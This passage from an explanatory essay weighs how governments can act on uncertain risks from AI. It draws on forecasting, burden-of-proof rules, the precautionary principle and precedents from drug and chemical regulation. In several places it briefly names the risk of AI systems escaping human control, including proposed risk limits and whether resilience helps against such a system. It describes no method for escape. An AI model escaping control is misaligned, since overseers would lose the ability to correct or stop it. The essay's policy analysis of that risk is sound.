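That is a reason to distrust the formula when the probability rests only on somebody's say-so, not to ignore all small probabilities. Douglas mentions that American regulators limit some cancer-causing chemicals to a lifetime risk of one in a million. Unlike the mugger, the regulators have a mechanism by which the chemicals cause cancer and data from higher doses, though the extrapolation is disputable. People who warn about AI have less support for their probabilities than the regulators but more than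 the mugger, so it is important to know how good those probabilities are.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable for governments to use. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by reasoning from a reliable theory, as astronomers can partly do with asteroids. For extinction of this kind, there are no similar events and no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

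A forecasting tournament held in 2022 illustrates the problem. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events such as elections, put it at 0.38%.

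A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimate of a rare risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who is always exactly right about the odds and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of every rare disaster by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are biased upward, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

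These are strong reasons not to trust any particular number, but they don't imply that the risk is low. A government that takes no precautions is also acting on a view about p, even if it never states one. Price adds that because doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities.

The unreliability matters more for some precautions than for others. The table again counts extinction as a loss of $8,000 trillion and assumes that each precaution would remove the whole risk and create no new one.

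| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 1 in a million | Take it | Take it |
| $8 trillion | 0.1% | Take it | Take it |
| $80 trillion | 1% | Forgo it | Take it |
| $400 trillion | 5% | Forgo it | Forgo it |

The cheapest measure would be worth taking even if the two medians were both thousands of times too high. Whether to take one that costs $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year, depends on which group is right, and there is no good way to find out. The objection is therefore much stronger against stopping AI development than against spending a few billion dollars on safety research.

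Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, independently of cost, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to bans and licences, but much less to government-funded research.

### Surprising hypotheses

Others argue that the risk is improbable because the story behind it is so surprising. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. The best-known argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on this hypothesis.

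In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability and so needs strong evidence to be credible. He gives several reasons for assigning the singularity hypothesis a low prior. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Another is that rapid growth tends to level off. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the trend in world population to infinity in 2026.

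Thorstad may well be right that we should not have much confidence in the singularity hypothesis, but an improbable hypothesis can still have a probability well above one in a million. Suppose its prior probability is 1 in 100,000 and the arguments for it are weak, multiplying the odds only by ten. Its probability is then about 1 in 10,000, and if one singularity in ten ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 100,000. That is low enough to forgo most expensive precautions, but ten times too high to forgo an $8 billion precaution that would eliminate the risk.

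AI may also be dangerous without a full singularity. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could improve itself fast enough to affect safety. Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for the danger without assuming a singularity, but replies that these arguments have more to prove, because if AI develops more slowly and is less powerful, it is harder to explain how it could overpower everyone, and people have more time to react.

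METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some newer evidence on the first step of the hypothesis, that AI can speed up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

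A doubling of pace is much less than the sustained growth that Thorstad is sceptical about, and it could level off as population growth did. But a doubling is more likely if AI can speed up its own development, so it should raise the probability of at least the weaker version. Someone who settled on a very low probability in 2024 has reason to revise it upward.

### Irreversible mistakes and the chance to learn

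The formula p < C/L assumes that people decide once, with what they know at the time, but often they can wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions about developing wild land. Owners who preserve an ancient forest now can still have it cut down later, but nobody can restore it once it is gone. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the forest's value, they should count the loss of that choice as an extra cost of cutting it down, even if they care only about average outcomes.

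An invented example shows how much can be lost by launching a technology before testing it. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and do permanent damage worth 100 if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is not. Launching it now is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100), or 4.5 on average, which is better than abandoning it. But if a year of tests would reveal for certain whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55 on average, because the developers would launch the technology only if it were safe.

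| Damage if it is dangerous | Alternative to launching now | Launch now only if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100, permanent | Abandon it | 9% |
| 100, permanent | Test for a year, then decide | 1% |
| 5, then the developers withdraw it | Test for a year, then decide | 17% |

The chance to learn lowers the risk threshold for an irreversible launch from 9% to 1%. If the developers could withdraw the technology before it did much harm, they could launch at a far higher risk and learn from the results.

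The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. If the year of tests revealed nothing and the developers then launched anyway, waiting would be worth 3.55, less than launching at once. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients can die while a useful drug awaits approval. Thorstad uses the value of learning to argue for doing less now. If the danger from AI is distant, he suggests, later generations will know more about it and be better able to pay for protection. That is sensible provided they get enough warning, but they would not get it if there were a sudden acceleration.

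### Large harms that people can recover from

Mass unemployment caused by AI would be much worse than the losses in the retraining example, but people would still be alive to notice and respond. L is then the damage done before the response takes effect, plus whatever the response cannot repair.

Suppose AI would cost a country $2 trillion in lost earnings if its government did nothing for many years, but $200 billion if the government noticed within a year or two and supported the people who lost work. For a precaution that costs $2 billion, the threshold is 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second. Both are stricter than the 5% in the retraining example and at least a thousand times looser than one in a million.

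A government can also take precautions in stages. It might pay now for better statistics and a plan to extend unemployment benefits, and spend heavily only if the figures worsen. It can tolerate a false negative this year if next year's data will correct it. This approach is safer the sooner the data would show a problem, but Anthropic's economists could have missed several hundred thousand additional unemployed people in the most exposed jobs. Recovery may also be slow or incomplete, as it was in the American towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports.

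## Who should have to prove what?

A ministry can use a threshold to decide what to do once it has a probability, but somebody has to supply the evidence behind that probability. If nobody does, one side wins by default, so each side in the AI dispute has a reason to say that the burden of proof lies with the other.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if all the evidence together falls short of the standard of proof. A company can have the first burden without the second. For example, a regulator might require a chemical maker to hand over its test results but still have to prove that the chemical is dangerous.

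Some disagreements need no default winner. Hahn and Oaksford point out that a court has to reach a decision, whereas people in a discussion may only want to adjust how strongly they believe something. Two economists can end an argument about AI and jobs with probabilities of 40% and 60%, and neither has to win. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) also questions the common assumption that one side in any argument must prove its claim or lose. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues, in reply to Hahn and Oaksford, that the courts' long experience with burdens is still a useful model for ordinary argument. The legal model is most useful when somebody has to act. A government deciding whether to pay for retraining or license an AI model must make a choice even if the disagreement remains.

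### Five rules for placing the burden

*Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of burden. An evidential burden falls on whoever defends the claim that is less plausible given what experts already know. A prudential burden also takes account of consequences, and applies when wrongly accepting a claim would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

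The most familiar rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. It stops people from inventing claims faster than others can check them. Even committed sceptics admit that they cannot identify a small share of reported UFOs, and a sceptic who had to explain every sighting would never finish. Many people narrow the rule to "whoever makes the positive claim", but Pigliucci and Boudry reject that version. Anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one, and sometimes the burden plainly lies with the person denying something. Historians have shown that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, so anyone who denies it has to produce the evidence.

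For null claims, this rule helps separate "nobody has shown that AI cost jobs" from "AI has cost no jobs". *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes a 1987 passage in which the sociologist Marcello Truzzi made this distinction. A sceptic who says only that a claim is unproved has nothing to prove, but a critic who says that it is false has made a claim too. The rule fails when nobody claims anything, because a company that released a dangerous product without saying anything about its safety would have no burden of proof.

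Another rule puts the burden on whoever wants change. *Burden Of Proof* (1998) treats a version of this as the general principle of ordinary argument, where the person who challenges the accepted view has to make the case. In policy, the rationale is that people know roughly how an existing arrangement works and have made plans around it. But asbestos was in use for decades, and this rule would have protected that use while workers kept breathing the dust. It can also be hard to say which side wants change, as when one side wants to release a new AI model and the other wants a new law to ban it.

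Many people would instead place the burden on whoever creates the risk. A company that sells a chemical takes the profit, while neighbours who never agreed to the risk may bear much of the harm. But refusing to act can create risks too. During an epidemic, the maker of a vaccine creates a risk of side effects, and an official who delays the vaccine leaves people exposed to the disease, yet this rule requires evidence only from the maker.

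It can also be efficient to require proof from whoever holds the evidence. A driver accused of having no licence can produce it, and a company can usually test its own product more easily than its customers can. AI developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. But courts do not make a murder suspect prove his innocence, even though he usually knows better than anyone where he was at the time of the killing.

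The remaining rule, the prudential burden, puts the burden of proof on the side that would do more harm if it won and was wrong. Prosecutors have to prove guilt because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. In an example from *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, we also expect reasons from anyone who tells us that a building site is safe to visit. Pigliucci and Boudry warn against applying this rule without regard to plausibility. If the seriousness of cancer were enough, the makers of phones and almost everything else would have to disprove a link between their products and cancer, however implausible the link was.

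### How the burden and the standard work together

In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012) asks how strong evidence should have to be, which also affects who should bear the burden. He begins with courts that punish past acts. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits. A higher standard can even increase the number of innocent people whom courts find liable, because weaker deterrence leads to more harmful acts and so to more investigations in which the authorities may blame the wrong person.

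Kaplow thinks a regulator deciding whether to allow something in future should weigh how many applicants are dangerous, how strongly the evidence points to danger, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In his example, a driving examiner should be more convinced that an applicant is safe if the licence is for hazardous loads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 applicants are dangerous drivers, and that a dangerous driver is three times as likely as a safe one to get a borderline score. Among applicants with that score, the odds of being dangerous are 10 × 3 to 90 × 1, or 1 to 3, so a quarter are dangerous. Suppose also that refusing a safe driver does 1 unit of harm, while licensing a dangerous one does 2 units for a car and 20 for a fuel tanker.

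For a car, the average loss from licensing a borderline applicant is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, and the average loss from refusing is 0.75 × 1, or 0.75, so the examiner should grant the licence. For a tanker, the average loss from licensing is 5, so the examiner should refuse an applicant with the same score, even though the applicant is more likely than not to be safe.

In this analysis, which side has the burden of persuasion matters only in a tie. An examiner who refuses anyone with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous applies the same rule whether the driver must show at least a 95% chance of being safe or the examiner must show more than a 5% chance of danger. In the solvent example, moving the burden changed the outcome only because the side with the burden always had to meet a 95% standard. Much of the argument about who should have to persuade whom is therefore about how high the standard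 should be.

Who has to gather the evidence still affects how much of it there will be. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that making companies show safety gives them a reason to study their products before anyone is hurt. If the regulator must prove danger, a company may do better by not studying them. However, a company that must show safety also has a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to detect harm.

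### Jobs and catastrophes

The table applies the five rules to the two kinds of null claim.

| Who has the burden | "AI has not cost jobs" | "This technology will not cause a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever makes the claim | The economist or official who says so | The developer, if it says so |
| Whoever wants change | Whoever proposes a new policy, such as retraining | The developer if the release is the change, or the government if a ban is |
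| Whoever creates the risk | AI developers and employers that use AI | The developer |
| Whoever holds the evidence | Employers, AI developers and statistical agencies | The developer, as far as anyone does |
| Whoever would do more harm by winning wrongly | Depends on the cost of the policy | Usually the developer, unless a restriction carries a comparable risk |

For catastrophes, most of the rules place the burden of proof on the developer. Their agreement is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems, because the rules partly depend on the same facts: one company builds the model, tests it and profits from it. The rules also diverge if the danger comes from misuse. An attacker who uses a model to design a virus creates much of the risk, but nobody can ask the attacker for evidence in advance.

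For claims about AI and jobs, the rules place the burden of proof on different people. An economist who says that AI has eliminated no jobs did not create the risk and cannot see a company's payroll records. It makes sense to divide the work, so that employers and developers supply data, the economist states how large an effect the data rule out, and anyone who wants an expensive policy explains why it would help. Later figures will usually reveal a mistake in either direction, so it matters less which side is presumed right until then.

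### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to settle who must prove what, and it has weak and strong forms. In 1992, 172 countries adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under its Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. This is the weak form, because it does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

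The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. Unlike the Rio text, it does not require the threat to be serious or the precaution to be cost-effective. It does not specify whether the proponent must prove the activity "probably harmless", "certainly harmless" or something in between.

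The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form as sensible. He considers it close to a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed any costly action on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids a country from building nuclear reactors, because of the risk of an accident, and also from going without them, because the country may then burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people.

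Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than benefits they never receive, assume that natural things are safe, and worry more about plane crashes than heatwaves because crashes come to mind more easily. Someone who sees only the danger of a nuclear reactor, for example, will think the principle clearly favours a ban.

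Defenders of the precautionary principle have answered by restricting it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats must also be realistic. If every option could end in disaster, these conditions aren't met, so the principle doesn't apply and can't lead to contradictory advice. Gardiner's conditions would not settle the argument about AI, because many supporters of AI care a great deal about the gains they expect, such as cures for diseases.

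Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argues in a 2015 book that a version of the precautionary principle cannot justify a precaution if the same version would also forbid it. Suppose speculative evidence of harm is enough to ban a food additive, and equally speculative evidence suggests that the ban would do comparable harm. That version of the principle cannot justify the ban. People who still want a precaution must find one that the principle does not also forbid, or require stronger evidence of harm until the principle favours one side. Steel's consistency test prevents paralysis, but somebody still has to compare the evidence on both sides, which is much of what Sunstein wanted regulators to do.

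Sachs defends burden-shifting more directly. He would apply it only to serious threats, and would let a company meet the burden by showing that the risk is acceptable or that the benefits outweigh it. The precaution could be a warning label instead of a ban. This rule does not paralyse anybody, because it applies to a company with a new product and not to people who leave things as they are. Its weakness is that nobody has to justify the harm that follows when a useful product never reaches the market. Sachs therefore answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis better than the related charge that the principle neglects some risks, although regulators could reduce the neglect by counting what is lost when a product is refused. He also concedes that the principle should not govern every risk.

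### Should AI developers have to show that their models are safe?

Akash Wasil and colleagues think the burden of proof should fall on developers of high-risk AI. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), they propose that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers show they are staying below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The burden would therefore cover some economic effects as well as catastrophes, though the economic limit is 100 times looser. The paper gives no time period for these figures, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is far greater than the same risk per century.

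The evidence could come from a model's answers, its internal workings, its training, and the company's security and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research on the internal workings had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

Critics reply that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, so a literal requirement to do so would amount to a ban. The rule of three partly supports this objection. Showing by trials alone that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and for an escape from human control, one trial might be a whole year of use. Developers would have to rely on theory and indirect evidence, which would leave more uncertainty.

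But the proposal asks for a bound on risk, not certainty. The developer of a small model that could not help anyone make a weapon might meet even a strict limit, so the requirement would ban only models whose danger was in real doubt. Whether that would be good depends on how likely the danger is and how much people would lose without those models. The objection that the requirement amounts to a ban does not address either question, but it is a reason for supporters to say which existing models would pass.

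Kapoor and Narayanan would place the heavier burden on governments. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a restriction needs more justification the more it has of three features:

- It responds to harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

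They support this partly with history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Fearing that criminals would use encryption software, the US government also restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

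Encryption is a good example of a precaution that would have done a lot of harm, and asbestos is an equally good example of one that came too late, but neither shows which of the two cases AI resembles. The second feature also applies much better to misuse than to loss of control, because if a model escaped its developer's control and did damage by itself, the developer would be directly responsible. A licensing law that Congress had debated and passed would not have the third feature.

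Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument for a heavy burden of proof is that restrictions may keep growing. They expect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the leading models' abilities within months. A government determined to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would then have to restrict those models too, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop adding them.

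### Ways around the deadlock

Wasil and colleagues want developers to supply evidence about how dangerous a model is, while Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to justify a particular remedy. A law could require both, with the developer reporting what its tests found and the government explaining why a restriction was better than a less drastic measure.

The burden can also move during an argument. In a murder trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt throughout, but if the defence raises self-defence, even on flimsy grounds, the prosecution may have to answer it. Pigliucci and Boudry, following the legal theorist Henry Prakken, call the first burden global and the second local. Similarly, a developer could have the global burden of showing that its model was safe enough, while a critic had the local burden of describing a plausible way for it to do harm, so the developer would not have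 to rule out every imaginable disaster. But this arrangement would not address a danger that no critic had thought of.

Governments can also require stronger evidence for more drastic measures. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. Like taking precautions in stages, this approach suits job losses better than a catastrophe that could happen with little warning, because the government might still be funding research when it needed to regulate.

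One compromise is to require evidence without requiring proof of safety. AI developers could have to disclose their test results and serious incidents, and large employers could have to report how they use AI and whether they have cut hiring. The requirement needs to include looking for problems, since a company that has run no tests has no bad results to disclose. Outsiders should also check some of the results. Pigliucci and Boudry note that readers may have a legitimate reason to doubt a researcher on a drug company's payroll, even if the research is impeccable.

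Some measures are worth taking whichever side is right. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments build up their ability to regulate before deciding how much regulation they need. Governments would protect employees who reveal dangers, fund the capacity to test models before release, and require developers to report information. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That may be optimistic if mandatory testing delays a release, but the measures would still cost far less than a ban.

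Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. Better screening would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI, so its supporters have to show only that the total risk of such an attack justifies the cost, not that AI makes one likely.

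Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record of paying for resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A well-prepared hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but its preparations would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. A government worried about losing control of an AI system would still have to decide whether a developer could go ahead without evidence that its model was safe.

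## How have medicine and chemical regulation handled claims of no risk?

For decades, regulators of medicines and chemicals have let products onto the market before anyone knows every harm they might do, and have had to work out what a company or an official may claim when a search for harm finds nothing.

### Words for a risk that nobody has found

The US government compensates people injured by vaccines and needs a scientific basis for judging their claims. It asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review eight kinds of vaccine. The resulting report, *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012), reaches 158 conclusions about whether a vaccine, or the injection itself, causes a particular illness.

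| What the evidence does | Conclusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Convincingly supports" a causal link | 14 | Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and seizures during a fever |
| "Favors acceptance" of a link | 4 | HPV vaccine and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction |
| Is "inadequate to accept or reject" a link | 135 | Hepatitis A vaccine and anaphylaxis |
| "Favors rejection" of a link | 5 | MMR vaccine and autism |

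The committee left out a fifth category, for evidence that convincingly supports the absence of a link, because it thought that degree of certainty was virtually impossible. A single well-documented case can establish that a vaccine is able to cause a reaction, as it did for meningococcal vaccine and anaphylaxis. The committee favoured rejecting a link only when good studies of whole populations found no increase in risk and there was no substantial evidence that the vaccine could cause the harm. It did not treat one such study as enough, however large, and it had four for autism.

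The last two rows both fit the phrase "no convincing evidence of harm", but they mean very different things. The committee warned readers not to conclude from "inadequate" that a vaccine was either safe or unsafe. It reached some of those 135 conclusions because studies conflicted, and others because there were no studies.

One weakness of the categories is that they omit the size of the risk. The committee accepted a link if one patient's illness clearly came from a vaccine, even if large studies had found no increase in the illness, because the most likely explanation is that the reaction is real but very rare. A parent also cannot tell from "favors rejection" whether the studies excluded a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

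The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, used to have a category, Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans". According to GreenFacts' *IARC classification*, an agent normally qualified only if evidence from both people and animals suggested that it did not cause cancer. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (Smith and Perfetti, 2019) counts 1,013 agents that IARC had classified by April 2019. Group 3, "not classifiable", had 499 of them, and Group 4 had one, caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon.

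IARC mostly reviews agents that somebody already suspects, so its classifications do not show that only one substance in a thousand is harmless. It also judges hazard, which IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) distinguishes from risk. Hazard concerns the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, while risk is the probability that a given exposure will do so. A claim that an agent poses no hazard therefore covers every dose that people might plausibly meet, which makes it much harder to support than a claim about the amount in a nylon shirt.

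When IARC (2019) revised its rules, it abolished Group 4 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. Reviewers can now add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer, but the agent still gets the same label as one that has hardly been tested. Smith and Perfetti examined a random sample of Group 3 and estimated that about a quarter of the group, or some 125 agents, belonged in Group 4. If they are even roughly right, IARC's labels leave out a good deal of reassuring evidence, and the Institute of Medicine's system, which separates "inadequate" evidence from evidence that "favors rejection", seems better.

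### The limit for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and specified how large a risk companies had to rule out. Until then, companies could win approval for a type 2 diabetes drug mainly by showing that it lowered blood sugar. But diabetes also makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, and doctors worried that some of the drugs increased that risk further. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of a popular drug, rosiglitazone, and estimated that it increased heart attacks by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the drug might have added almost no risk or nearly doubled it.

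The trials that companies ran before approval were too small to settle such questions. FDA (2018) counted the heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the original applications for three later drugs: 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Researchers compare such counts using the risk ratio, the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. If two groups of equal size have d events between them, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2/√d. With 40 events and an estimated ratio of 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.54 to 1.86, which includes a rise in risk of more than 80%.

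FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to look at the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio. What happened next depended on where it fell:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to bring the limit below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

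These limits work like the margin in an equivalence test, except that they cap only increases in risk. The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit were below 1.8. An interval that narrow would start at about 1.25, so the company would have met the limit while showing that its drug was harmful. The document was formally a recommendation, but the FDA applied it to every new diabetes drug, even when earlier trials had given no cause for concern.

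The size of trial follows from the standard error. For a drug that has no effect on the heart to have a 90% chance of meeting a limit M, the trial needs about

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

events. That is about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for a limit of 1.3. If 3% of patients have an event each year, 610 events require about 10,000 patients for two years. Companies therefore recruited older and sicker people, who have more heart attacks. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 patients, nearly 80% of them with existing cardiovascular disease, and recorded 1,222 events, compared with 40 before approval. A trial of semaglutide, which the company ran before approval to meet the 1.8 limit, was to continue until it had at least 122.

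A drug that met the stricter limit could still do a lot of harm. If 3% of patients would have an event each year anyway, a risk ratio just below 1.3 means almost 9 extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. The FDA asked companies to exclude an "unacceptable increase" in risk, and it weighed whatever risk remained against the benefits of treating diabetes. It never claimed that a drug within the limit had "no risk".

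By October 2018 companies had completed trials of eight drugs. None increased the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, and some reduced it. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that the FDA later approved two of them, Jardiance and Victoza, for preventing cardiovascular deaths. The trials also revealed harms they were not designed to rule out. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. According to AJMC's *After FDA panel vote some see next generation of cardiovascular safety trials*, Nissen had predicted unexpected findings of this kind because doctors learn things from large trials that they were not looking for.

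Rosiglitazone was tested in a large trial called RECORD. PowerPak's *Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (CVOTs)* gives a ratio of 0.99 for its main outcome, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.16, whose upper end is below 1.3. But that outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital stays for any cardiovascular cause. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14 and the interval reached 1.63, so the trial did not exclude the 43% increase that had caused the alarm. Critics also complained that patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The FDA lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone in 2013, after most doctors had stopped prescribing it.

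In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 limits. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explains that none of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes, and that the agency's advisers wanted it to require large trials after approval only when earlier trials gave a warning sign. Companies would instead need at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug, including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. If 1% of patients had an event each year and the comparison group was the same size, there would be about 80 events in total, and a harmless drug would typically have an upper limit of about 1.55.

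Eight clean results out of eight support this change less strongly than they seem to. Even if 31% of new diabetes drugs were dangerous to the heart, eight chosen independently would all be harmless 5% of the time. These eight were not independent, because they came from only three classes of drug. The requirement may also have contributed to the results, if companies dropped doubtful drugs early because they knew they would have to run a large trial. The new approach is reasonable for another drug in a familiar class, but the old trials are weak evidence about the safety of drugs that work in a new way.

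### A vaccine risk too rare for the trials

Even a very large trial can miss a risk that matters. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and the first American vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 other infants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Within a year doctors were reporting more cases, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Later estimates put the extra risk at around 1 in 10,000.

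The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran large trials. Merck's trial of RotaTeq followed about 68,000 infants, half of whom got the vaccine. In the six weeks after a dose, there were six cases of intussusception among the vaccinated infants and five among the others. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of Rotarix followed about 63,000 infants and recorded six cases among the vaccinated and seven among the others within a month of a dose. Regulators approved both vaccines, believing that neither raised the risk of intussusception as RotaShield had.

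The trials supported a narrower claim. By the rule of three, data on 34,000 vaccinated infants could have put an upper limit of about 1 in 11,000 on the risk only if none of them had developed intussusception, which also occurs without vaccination. The 95% interval from the Rotarix trial allowed for up to 2.2 extra cases per 10,000 infants, more than twice the later estimate for RotaShield.

Once millions of infants had received the new vaccines, researchers in several countries found a small increase in intussusception. American studies published in 2014 estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and about 5 for Rotarix. At those rates, the vaccines would have caused, on average, half an extra case in Merck's trial and fewer than two in GlaxoSmithKline's, so neither trial had much chance of detecting the risk.

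Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines. Manish Patel and colleagues estimated in 2011 that Rotarix caused about 96 cases of intussusception and 5 deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil, while preventing about 80,000 hospital stays and 1,300 deaths from diarrhoea. The benefit far outweighed the risk, although some parents may have understood from the trials that there was no risk.

### Who has to test a chemical?

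Drug companies have to supply evidence before they can sell a drug. American chemical regulators have often had to supply the evidence themselves, and a Supreme Court ruling on benzene made this harder.

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that nobody had identified a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk".

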